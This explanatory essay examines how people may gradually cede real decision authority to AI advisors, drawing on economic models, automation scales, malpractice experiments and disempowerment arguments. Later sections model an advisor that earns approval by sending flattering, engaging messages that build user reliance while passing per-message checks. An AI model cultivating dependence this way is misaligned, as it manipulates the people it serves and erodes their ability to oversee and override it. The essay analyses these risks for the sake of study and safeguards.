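# The gradual surrender of human decisions to AI advisors

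## What does it mean to hand decision authority to an advisor?

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends what to do but leaves a person or organization formally free to decide otherwise. Doctors, managers, lawyers and officials consult such systems, as do people choosing a job or a pension. Researchers in economics, engineering, political theory and AI safety have asked whether people who keep the right to decide could still end up routinely following their advisors' recommendations. This may simply be a sensible division of labor. It may also be a loss of control that people notice late and find hard to reverse, and it could lack legitimacy, because deciding well does not by itself give a decision-maker the right to rule.

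### A hospital budget committee

Suppose a hospital committee meets every spring to decide which requests for equipment and building work to fund. For a sense of scale, a capital-budget dashboard in continuing-education material from Vizient (2025), a US company that works with hospitals, lists 35 requests ready for committee approval, with a projected spend of about 55 million dollars.

In the first year, the committee members read the requests and ask an AI advisor questions, such as how often a scanner has broken down and what a replacement would cost. Then they argue and vote. In the second year, they ask the advisor to rank all 35 requests, and they review the list and move a few items up or down. By the third year, the advisor's rankings have a good record and the agenda is crowded. The chair proposes approving the ranking as it stands, and the members pass the motion without any of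 them having opened the attachments.

The committee's powers are the same in all three years, but its control over decisions changes. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the two in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the recognized right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. Their examples involve people rather than AI, such as shareholders who barely control their board, boards controlled by their top executives, and executives who approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

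In their model a principal holds the right to decide and an agent proposes projects. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability $E$, the agent with probability $e$. An informed principal picks her own favorite. An uninformed one approves whatever the informed agent proposes, since choosing blind could turn out much worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$, and the principal's expected payoff is

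$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is the value of her favorite project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favorite, and $g_P(E)$ is what it costs her to become informed.

Suppose the AI advisor knows what it is doing nine times in ten ($e = 0.9$). If the committee informs itself on 80 percent of requests in the first year, 40 percent in the second and none in the third, the advisor's real authority goes from 18 percent of decisions to 54 and then to 90. (In the remaining tenth the advisor is ignorant too, and in the model it then recommends buying nothing.)

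This can happen even if the committee isn't lazy. Informing itself is worth $EB(1-e\alpha)$ to the committee, leaving aside the effort required. With $\alpha$ also at 0.9, the first year's reading gains the committee about 0.15$B$ per decision over approving unread. If the members value the time spent reading at more than that, they are better off, by their own standards, approving without reading the attachments. If both $e$ and $\alpha$ rise to 0.99, the gain drops to about 0.016$B$, so the committee has less reason to check a better advisor. But Aghion and Tirole take $\alpha$ as given, and a committee that has stopped reading has little chance of noticing that $\alpha$ has fallen.

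They also see a benefit, since a subordinate whose proposals are usually accepted has more reason to look for good ones. Software probably doesn't need that encouragement. The committee mostly gains time, and perhaps a better ranking than it would have produced itself.

### Advice, deference, delegation and handover

In the first year, the committee treats the advisor's answers as advice, with members weighing them alongside everything else they know and making their own judgment. People often treat recommendations this way. In the pension experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), nearly a fifth of participants did not revise their portfolio after an AI recommendation, and the rest moved only part of the way toward the recommendation.

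Deference means adopting someone else's judgment on a question in place of one's own. The committee defers in the third year, when it has no judgment of its own to compare with the list. Reliance is the share of decisions in which a person does what the advisor recommends *because* the advisor recommends it. If in the second year the members read everything, agree with the list on 30 requests for their own reasons, and give way to it on the other five, their reliance is 5 in 35. In the third year they approve the same sort of list unread, so their reliance is 35 in 35. The members' reasons are hard to observe, since the minutes of the two meetings could be identical.

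Delegating means deliberately giving another party the authority to make certain decisions, on terms the grantor can set and revoke. (Aghion and Tirole use the word more narrowly, for a grant that the grantor cannot overrule.) The hospital committee would be delegating if it resolved that the advisor may approve replacements below a certain price for one year, with a report every quarter. The committee has passed no such resolution. Its members have deferred to the advisor without delegating, so they have never discussed terms, limits or an end date.

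A handover is a deliberate, general transfer of control over society's direction to AI. A hospital committee could not carry one out. In late 2026, people began to dispute openly whether humanity ever should.

### The ladder from informing to acting alone

Engineers have ranked ways of dividing work between people and machines since the 1970s. The usual source is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous machines were not yet possible, and intermediate levels of automation offered some of their benefit. The scale has ten levels, which this section groups into four.

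| Rung | 1978 levels | What the machine does | The hospital committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | 2 | Lays out the options | Year one |
| Recommends | 3 to 5 | Narrows the options, suggests one, or carries out its suggestion once a person approves | Year two and, on paper, year three |
| Acts unless vetoed | 6 | Gives a person limited time to object, then acts | Year three in practice |
| Acts alone | 7 to 10 | Acts, then reports always, on request, at its own discretion, or never | Not reached |

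At level 1 the machine offers no help. The third year is hard to place. Formally the committee is at level 5, because nothing happens until it votes. But a vote that automatically follows the ranking works much like staying silent when one could object, which is level 6. The levels classify what the machine may do, but it produced a ranked list in both the second and third years, and the change was in how the members used that list.

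Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, doubt that the levels form a ladder. If a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are, the machine may hold the power even at a supposedly low level, such as fetching options. An advisor that left six requests off the hospital's list without telling anyone would have decided those requests while only "informing". Johnson and colleagues also point out that Sheridan and Verplank drew up their table for "a single elemental decisive step", whereas later writers applied it to whole systems. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". The ladder is still useful for describing what a machine is permitted to do, but it is a poor measure of who is in control.

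The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this scale's descendants through the standard levels of driving automation to current scales for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One current scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper argues that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still rank low on the scale if its developers make it consult the user before every action. If so, a hospital does not have to give its AI advisor more autonomy merely because the advisor has improved.

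### What advisors can do in December 2026, and what people let them do

Current AI advisors can compare alternatives, answer objections and restate their case over a long conversation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) lists life planning, medicine, law and public administration among the fields where people use them. Agents built on the same models browse the web, run code, write documents and operate ordinary software. An advisor with these abilities could read all 35 requests and their attachments, rank them, defend the ranking to each member in turn, and then place the orders.

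Few organizations let AI agents carry out decisions without human approval. Only 10 percent of enterprises did in a survey of 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries by TCS, an IT services company with an interest in the subject, according to Gadgets Magazine's *Executives like AI's productivity boost* (2026). Individuals show a similar reluctance. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisors that differed in whether their verdicts, their reasons or both matched the person's own values. The participants then chose which advisor, if any, they would use for new tasks. They declined all three in 12 percent of choices when they would only consult the advisor, and in 38 percent when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so the figures describe stated willingness, but greater reluctance to let an advisor act is plausible.

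People seem reluctant to let AI advisors reach the top of the ladder, but the hospital committee never went near it. The TCS figure also doesn't measure how many of the other 90 percent of enterprises read what they approve. There is some reason to doubt that they all do. Managers and executives usually do the approving. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3 percent of employees.

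### Drift and takeover

The hospital lost control to its advisor through drift. Real authority moved in small steps, each of which somebody had a decent reason to take, and nobody ever decided to give up control. This could have happened even if the advisor had no goals of its own and its list was honest and competent every year. Most accounts of how people might lose control to AI instead describe a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against the will of the people in charge, after a sudden jump in ability or through a coordinated betrayal.

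*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea to whole economies, cultures and states. An advisor may also have aims of its own, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one that acts only by talking, and gains control as reliance on it grows. But drift does not require such aims, which makes it hard to guard against. Someone watching for a takeover can look for deception or for a system exceeding its permissions, but would find neither in the hospital.

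A skeptic can fairly reply that if nobody gave anything up, nothing is lost, since the committee could still read the attachments next spring. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept much of this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They note that people delegate all the time, and that delegation does not disempower them while they keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They worry about the case where people lose those means of revision but keep the formal right to decide.

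### When drift is harmless

An accountant who uses a calculator defers to it completely on long division, which gives it real authority over the digits. No one minds, because she chose the calculation, knows what the answer is for, and can check it by hand or on another calculator. Kulveit and colleagues use the same example to show what is new about AI. The calculator took over arithmetic but left people to understand when and how to apply it, and AI systems increasingly do that too.

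Drift starts to matter when the choice of goals passes to the advisor along with the work. To rank 35 requests, an advisor has to weigh a leaking roof against a faster scanner, and the comfort of patients on one ward against waiting times on another. Setting those weights requires a view of what the hospital is for. In the first year the committee members supplied that view by arguing. If they never gave the advisor any weights, then by the third year they are deferring to it on goals as well as calculations, because the ranking uses weights that no member chose.

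The power to take the decision back matters just as much. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that approval is largely a formality unless the human reviewer has evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. The third-year committee has the authority, the means and, in unopened attachments, the evidence, but it has given itself no time to weigh that evidence.

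Two well-studied effects can weaken this power further. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Even a member who opened an attachment and found a mistake might still assume that the list was right. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken over part of it. The hospital would discover deskilling only if the committee decided years later to rank the requests itself and found that the staff who used to prepare the comparisons had left or forgotten how.

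## Why would institutions keep handing over more decisions?

The hospital committee had less reason to read as its advisor improved. A heavy workload, a short deadline, a competitor that checks less or the prospect of a lawsuit can have the same effect, even if the advisor never gets better.

### How much checking is worth the effort

In Aghion and Tirole's model the principal chooses how hard to work at informing herself. Knowing the facts gains her $B$ if the advisor is ignorant and $B - \alpha B$ if it isn't, or $(1-\alpha e)B$ on average, so she keeps working until a little more certainty would cost as much as it brings:

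$$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, let $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, and let the cost of effort be $E^2/2$, so that each further increase in certainty costs more than the last. The marginal cost is then $E$, and the principal chooses $E = 1 - 0.9e$.

| Advisor knows the facts ($e$) | Principal informs herself ($E$) | Advisor's real authority | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
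| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The principal holds the formal right to decide in every row. The advisor's real authority, $(1-E)e$, equals $0.9e^2$. It grows with the square of the advisor's competence because a better advisor has an answer more often and also gives the principal less reason to look for her own. Her payoff rises with each row, so it is hard to say at which step she should have refused.

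This also leads her to approve some worthless projects. Suppose $\alpha$ is the chance that she and the advisor favor the same project, and that she gets nothing from the advisor's favorite when they differ (a special case in the paper). The number of worthless projects she approves then rises from about 2 per 100 decisions with the weakest advisor to about 8 with the strongest. She tolerates this because she saves effort, and because the cases in which neither party knows anything fall from more than 22 in 100 to about 4.

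This depends on $\alpha$ staying where it was. If it fell to 0.5 and she didn't notice, she would go on informing herself 14.5 percent of the time, and her payoff would drop from 0.87 to 0.54, which is less than she had with the weakest advisor. If she did notice, she would raise $E$ to 0.525 and get 0.61.

The table leaves out the extra effort that a human subordinate makes when his boss interferes less. Here $e$ rises only because developers release better models, whereas the model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* depends on the user's growing reliance.

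### Crowded desks and short deadlines

An advisor can gain authority without getting any better if the principal takes on more advisors. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who must divide limited attention among several agents. In the illustration, a principal with $m$ advisors informs herself on a share $E = (1-0.9e)/m$ of each one's proposals. At $e = 0.5$, that share falls from 55 percent with one advisor to 11 percent with five, and each advisor's real authority roughly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.45.

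In the same model, a principal would take on unlimited subordinates if keeping them cost nothing. Salaries normally prevent this. AI agents use computing time but draw no salary, so a manager could easily face more proposals than any human staff would write.

Sharing the work of checking among several people can make matters worse. If five principals split the benefits equally, each gets a fifth of what her own checking yields and hopes that somebody else will do it. At $e = 0.5$, each of them informs herself about 8 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one knows the facts is about a third. A single principal would know them 55 percent of the time. By this reasoning the hospital's committee may be a worse check on the advisor than one conscientious administrator. (The result can reverse if everyone can do a little checking cheaply and nobody can do much.)

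Deadlines matter because checking takes time. In another version of the model, the principal starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, and the project earns nothing while she investigates. Suppose a check takes an hour on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. Ignoring interest, if $\alpha$ is 0.9, she should approve without checking unless the project will stay useful for more than nine hours. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the threshold is 99 hours. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have little choice but to approve it.

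Military targeting can involve much tighter time limits. An officer who receives a recommended target that will move in ten minutes can't do an hour's checking. Under the model, the officer would approve the strike, but this result depends on the assumption that acting on unread advice is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. A strike on the wrong building is much worse than no strike, so an officer who can't rule out that mistake has good reason to refuse. Urgency shifts authority to the advisor when inaction is the greater danger, as it might be for a ship's crew facing an incoming missile.

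### Rivals who check less

Kulveit and colleagues see competition as a major reason institutions would hand over more decisions. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, suppliers and the use of resources. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then fall behind companies that give up more control, and might eventually go out of business. They expect governments to feel the same pressure, since a state that relies on people for its defense or economic planning may fall behind one that relies on AI.

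They add that people may stop learning a skill before any machine can replace it. If a firm expects to automate a task in five years, it has little reason to train anyone to do that task now, and young workers have little reason to learn it. The human alternative then gets worse, which makes switching to AI look more sensible when the time comes. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but they have few equivalent obligations for AI systems.

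Kulveit and colleagues argue for these effects without measuring them. In the illustration, suppose one firm keeps informing itself 55 percent of the time after its advisor has reached $e = 0.95$. Its payoff is 0.78, against 0.87 for a rival that has cut its checking to 14.5 percent. A gap of about a tenth could ruin a firm with thin margins. If $\alpha$ then falls to 0.5 for both firms and neither notices, the careful firm gets 0.61 and its rival 0.54. So careful firms are at a disadvantage until the advisors stop serving their users well, and they benefit from their caution only if the bad advice affects financial results before they have closed.

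Competitive pressure is probably uneven, too. A trading firm that reviews every order will soon know what the reviews cost, while a hospital budget committee faces little competition and may not find out for years whether it bought the right scanner. Most enterprises in the TCS survey still required human approval, which suggests that competition has not yet forced them to drop it, though it may have made approval quicker.

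### The doctor who overrules the machine

Of these pressures, liability has the best evidence. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, two law professors and a computer scientist, argued that malpractice law would eventually drive doctors to defer to machines. A doctor is negligent if her work falls below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful practitioner would do. They reasoned that once a system is demonstrably better at diagnosis than people, a hospital that doesn't use it falls below that standard if something goes wrong. A doctor who has the system and overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk", because the machine was more likely to be right.

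Other legal scholars worried instead that a doctor who followed an AI's unusual recommendation might lose a malpractice lawsuit, because courts tend to favor established treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in an experiment with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts use juries.

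Each participant read about Ella, an ovarian cancer patient whose doctor consults the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The system recommends either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Ella is harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

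Tacconelli and colleagues found that all three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting a standard recommendation than for accepting it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting came out about equal. But a doctor who rejects the standard recommendation also gives a nonstandard dose, so the comparison mixes the two things. Sorting the average American ratings by the dose that Ella received separates them:

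| Dose Ella received | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor's rating was 0.42 points lower when she overruled the AI, whichever dose she gave. This supports Froomkin and colleagues on the direction of the pressure, but the pressure looks fairly mild, since even the lowest of the four ratings is above the middle of the scale. German laypeople similarly rated a doctor 0.30 points lower for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice. They rated doctors who gave the nonstandard dose almost the same with or without the AI's support. The German physicians rated accepting a nonstandard recommendation about as highly as accepting a standard one, so the AI's support seems to have mattered a good deal to the people most like the experts a German court would use.

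Radiology is a simpler case, because the AI may catch something the doctor misses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. They thought the radiologist was more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it without AI. If so, a hospital that installs an AI advisor makes it riskier for its doctors to disagree with it.

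Blame also depends on what jurors know and how doctors work with AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* covers a follow-up in which the reactions of nearly 300 mock jurors varied with how the radiologist had used the technology. The pressure on doctors to agree with the AI can therefore change if hospitals change how doctors work with it or courts let jurors hear its error rates.

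Too few real negligence cases have involved medical AI to check these results against. The experiments also measure only how jurors react once a patient has been harmed, while a doctor's overall risk depends on how likely that harm is in the first place. If she overrides a bad recommendation, she may prevent the harm, and then nobody sues her. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may therefore still be safer overruling it, though one who is merely uneasy has more reason to go along.

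Froomkin and colleagues also describe a danger that courts would have trouble seeing. If nearly all the cases in a medical database come from machine diagnoses, and doctors act on those diagnoses, there may be no data left to show that a particular diagnosis is consistently wrong. They propose that the standard of care require a doctor's meaningful participation, much like legal duties of human oversight. Hospitals would then have to pay for both the doctor and the machine. Froomkin and colleagues concede that cost-cutting could push doctors out even if malpractice law didn't.

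### Why institutions that need people tend to serve them

So far the loss falls on whoever holds the right to decide. Kulveit and colleagues argue that everyone else could lose as well, including people who never consult an advisor. They observe that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think people can easily underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

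In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies need people to make their products and people with wages to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever they thought of their subjects. Even a dictator needs police officers to come to work and follow orders, and they can refuse.

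If AI does more of the work, people lose influence, even when no AI system disobeys anyone. Strikers have less leverage when a machine can replace them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to invest in its citizens' skills or fear their displeasure. AI systems may also pursue an institution's existing incentives more effectively than its staff did, including incentives that were already bad for people.

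The losses can then spread. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to protect themselves. Attempts to fix this may move the problem elsewhere. For example, paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would make up for lost wages, but people would become more dependent on the state just as the state came to depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end point where humanity can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case might be unable to secure food and energy. They also describe a milder version in which people are richer than ever but have little say.

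Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI advisors mainly in government. They imagine politicians who still make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections go on as before. These politicians are in the same position as the hospital committee in its third year, except that they govern a country and citizens could not easily find out whether they had read anything.

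Their nearest historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on outside income such as oil revenue. With less need to tax their citizens, these governments have had more freedom to ignore them, and have used the money to keep elites and armies loyal. The comparison may understate the danger, since an oil state still needs human officials and police. It may also overstate it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. (Norway also kept taxing its citizens, so it is an imperfect counterexample.)

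### Resistance and delay

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this account runs in one direction, with companies, states and cultures making one another worse while people mostly watch. Jedlička finds this unlikely because earlier technologies provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers struck in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were.

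Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence. Fear of losing control could lead people to prevent it. Jedlička calls a sufficiently large reaction of this kind a "social singularity", meaning a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI before the technology arrives.

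This is a good argument against treating disempowerment as inevitable, but it works less well against drift like the hospital's. The weavers could see the looms and count their lost wages, while committee members who approve a list unread have lost nothing they are likely to notice and may welcome the time saved. Jedlička relies partly on reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat, and a person who still has the formal right to decide may never feel that urge. A fight over jobs might still slow the spread of AI advisors as a side effect.

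The two positions partly overlap. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might notice and coordinate, but argue that the same economic pressures would by then be shaping politics and opinion. They disagree about how strong the resistance would be compared with those pressures, and neither side has measured it.

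Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, raise a different doubt. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For instance, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but they will still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that widespread use in safety-critical fields can lag invention by decades.

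Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. Choosing between repairing a leaking roof and buying a faster scanner is open-ended. If they are right, $e$ is lower for such decisions than an advisor's record on other work suggests, and a committee that understood this would keep reading.

Slow organizations are an obstacle to the economy-wide replacement of people that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they do less to stop real authority from shifting to AI while people keep their jobs. Regulation, professional norms and inertia mostly slow changes that somebody has to approve, such as a new license or procedure, and the hospital committee didn't need approval to stop reading. Slow-changing rules could even speed up the shift. If every decision needs a human signature and AI increases the number of decisions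 to sign, the same few people have less time for each, like the principal with five advisors.

Kapoor and colleagues don't think delay is enough protection. They say existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform to keep working, and they criticize people who defend the status quo for its own sake. A hospital that took this view might use the extra years to hire more reviewers, or to plant a few errors in the advisor's list each spring and see whether anyone found them.

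## How could an AI that only gives advice come to decide?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal checks less when her advisor improves or she has less time. An advisor could also gain authority through the way it talks. Someone who consults a friendly, attentive AI every day may come to follow its advice more readily even if the advice never gets better.

An old idea in AI safety, called boxing, is to give a powerful system no means of acting on the world and let it only answer questions. The system seems harmless because people can always ignore its answers. But writers on boxing worried from the start that a persuasive system could act through the people who read its answers. Adam Oberman of McGill University turns that worry into a mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*.

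### Reliance that grows with use

The model divides time into rounds. In each round the advisor sends a message and the person acts. With probability $\varepsilon_t$ she does what the message recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway, so $\varepsilon_t$ is her reliance in round $t$. The chance that she is in some situation $y$ in the next round is therefore

$$P(y) = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,P_{\text{own}}(y) + \varepsilon_t\,P_{\text{advised}}(y)$$

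Here $P_{\text{own}}(y)$ is the chance of reaching $y$ from her current situation if she acts on her own, and $P_{\text{advised}}(y)$ is the chance if she follows the message, $m_t$. The advisor has no influence when $\varepsilon_t$ is 0, and when $\varepsilon_t$ is 1 it controls her actions as directly as if it were taking them itself.

Oberman gives the example of driving directions. At first the driver compares the suggested route with the one she had in mind. The suggestions are usually right, so she stops comparing, and a year later she follows them turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but her reliance has grown:

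$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

The term $\eta(m_t)$ measures how strongly a message builds reliance. It is high for flattering or engaging messages and can be zero for a plain answer. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ slows the growth as less independence remains, and $\delta$ is the share of reliance that fades each round. If $\eta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, reliance climbs from zero toward one half and reaches a quarter after about 34 rounds. If $\delta$ is 0 instead, reliance approaches 1.

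A message can make a person more reliant on an AI even when it recommends what they were about to do anyway. A reviewer who checked the conversation for bad advice wouldn't find any.

### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can secure for herself whatever the advisor says. Suppose that in each round she chooses between a hard task that she values, worth 1, and an easy alternative, worth 0. On her own she would always do the hard task. The worst possible advisor always recommends the easy one, and she goes along with probability $\varepsilon$, so she can count on only $1-\varepsilon$ per round. The general definition is

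$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

where $u$ describes what she cares about, $\pi$ is her plan, $\sigma$ is the advisor's way of choosing messages, and $V$ is the value she ends up with. She picks the best plan she can against the worst messages the advisor could send.

By this definition she loses power as her reliance grows, even if the advisor is kind. Suppose it always recommends the hard task. Her life is exactly as it was, and she gets 1 in every round. Her guarantee has still dropped to $1-\varepsilon$, because she would go along just as often if the recommendations changed. (Political theorists who write about domination similarly count a power to interfere against a person's freedom even if nobody uses it.)

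This may seem too strict, since a patient who trusts a good doctor has given up the same kind of guarantee. Oberman therefore also keeps a running account of how the person is doing. It adds the damage to her situation and the guarantee she has lost, then subtracts a credit for the advisor's actual help. The total is zero for the kind advisor, which shows that a person can be no worse off and still have little protection if the advisor changes.

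Oberman proves that more reliance never improves the guarantee, whatever the person cares about. The proof assumes that the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done on her own, including carrying on as before. This is realistic for a chatbot that can write any text. If an advisor could recommend only the easy task but earned its reward when the hard one went well, more obedience would make that reward harder to earn.

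### When building dependence pays

In the model, developers reward the advisor for approval, such as users' ratings of its replies, and the advisor has no secret plan. In each round it either answers, giving the most useful reply, or cultivates, sending something engaging or flattering that is slightly less useful. Answering earns approval of $q + \alpha\varepsilon$, and cultivating earns $q - c + \alpha\varepsilon$. The term $\alpha\varepsilon$ reflects the assumption that people who already defer to an advisor second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher.

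Cultivating therefore costs $c$ now and adds $\eta(1-\varepsilon)$ to reliance from the next round on. That extra reliance earns $\alpha\eta(1-\varepsilon)$ in the next round, a little less in the one after as it fades, and so on. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight that the advisor's objective puts on approval one round later compared with approval now. The later approval is then worth

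$$\gamma\alpha\eta(1-\varepsilon)\left[1+\gamma(1-\delta)+\gamma^2(1-\delta)^2+\dots\right] = \frac{\gamma\alpha\eta(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With a new user, $\varepsilon$ is 0, and one cultivating message pays for itself if this exceeds $c$. Rearranging gives a threshold for the discount factor:

$$\gamma > \gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

Below the threshold the best policy is always to answer, and any reliance fades. Above it, if reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to cultivate from the beginning and then stop. Each further message gains less because there is less independence left to win over, and the gain no longer covers the cost once reliance reaches

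$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{c(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\eta\gamma}$$

In Oberman's main example, the approval bonus $\alpha$ is 1, the cost $c$ is 0.1, the growth rate $\eta$ is 0.01, and nothing fades. The threshold is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. The formulas give the following results for three discount factors.

| Discount factor | Later approval from the first cultivating message | Rounds of cultivating | Reliance at the end |
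|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 |

The cost is 0.1 in every row. With a discount factor of 0.95, the amount the person can count on per round falls from 1 to about 0.53 after 64 rounds. The reward for approval is the same in all three cases, and only the weight on the future differs. Oberman concludes that safety testers need to examine how long a system will remember and deal with each user, as well as how it is disposed to behave.

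Fading doesn't necessarily help. In one case Oberman worked out numerically, with faster growth and some fading, the best policy is to cultivate forever, and reliance settles at two-thirds.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

The analysis so far assumes that the relationship never ends. If the advisor's memory is wiped after a fixed number of rounds and reliance returns to zero, a cultivating message has less time to raise approval. In a 15-round session, the first message can raise approval only in the remaining 14 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, the extra approval is worth 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 the advisor gives up by sending the message. In a 16-round session, it is worth 0.102. The advisor in Oberman's example therefore never cultivates in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round one.

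The person would hardly notice the sixteenth round. By the same arithmetic, the best policy in a 16-round session is a single cultivating message at the start, which raises her reliance to 1 percent. In a 50-round session, the best policy would be 27 such messages, which would raise her reliance to about 24 percent. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real assistant, so the number 15 has no practical meaning. But the example shows how a company could change its advisor's best policy just by lengthening the advisor's memory.

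### Checks, caps and resets

Suppose a company tests its advisor once, before launch, and confirms that users hardly rely on it. The company also requires that no message shift a user's behavior by more than her current reliance, $\varepsilon$, which is the probability that a message affects what she does. Every message passes, however large $\varepsilon$ has become, because a message that affects her only with probability $\varepsilon$ can't shift her behavior by more than $\varepsilon$. Oberman proves that for any limit on the loss short of losing everything, a patient enough advisor could pass this check at every step and still eventually exceed the limit.

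A cap on reliance works better when people outside the conversation enforce it. A hospital could cap reliance at 80 percent by having its committee decide one request in five without seeing the advisor's ranking. In the example of the hard and easy tasks, a person with that cap could always get at least 0.2 per round. But the advisor would still have a reason to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

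A cap is much less reassuring when a single decision has lasting effects. Oberman's general limit on the guarantee a person can lose is

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the cap, while the most she could ever have is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.95, a cap of 5 percent or more therefore promises nothing in general. Suppose the advisor keeps recommending that she sell a house she could never buy back, and the cap holds her reliance at 5 percent. She will more likely than not have sold it after 14 rounds, and after 50 the chance that she still owns it is about 8 percent.

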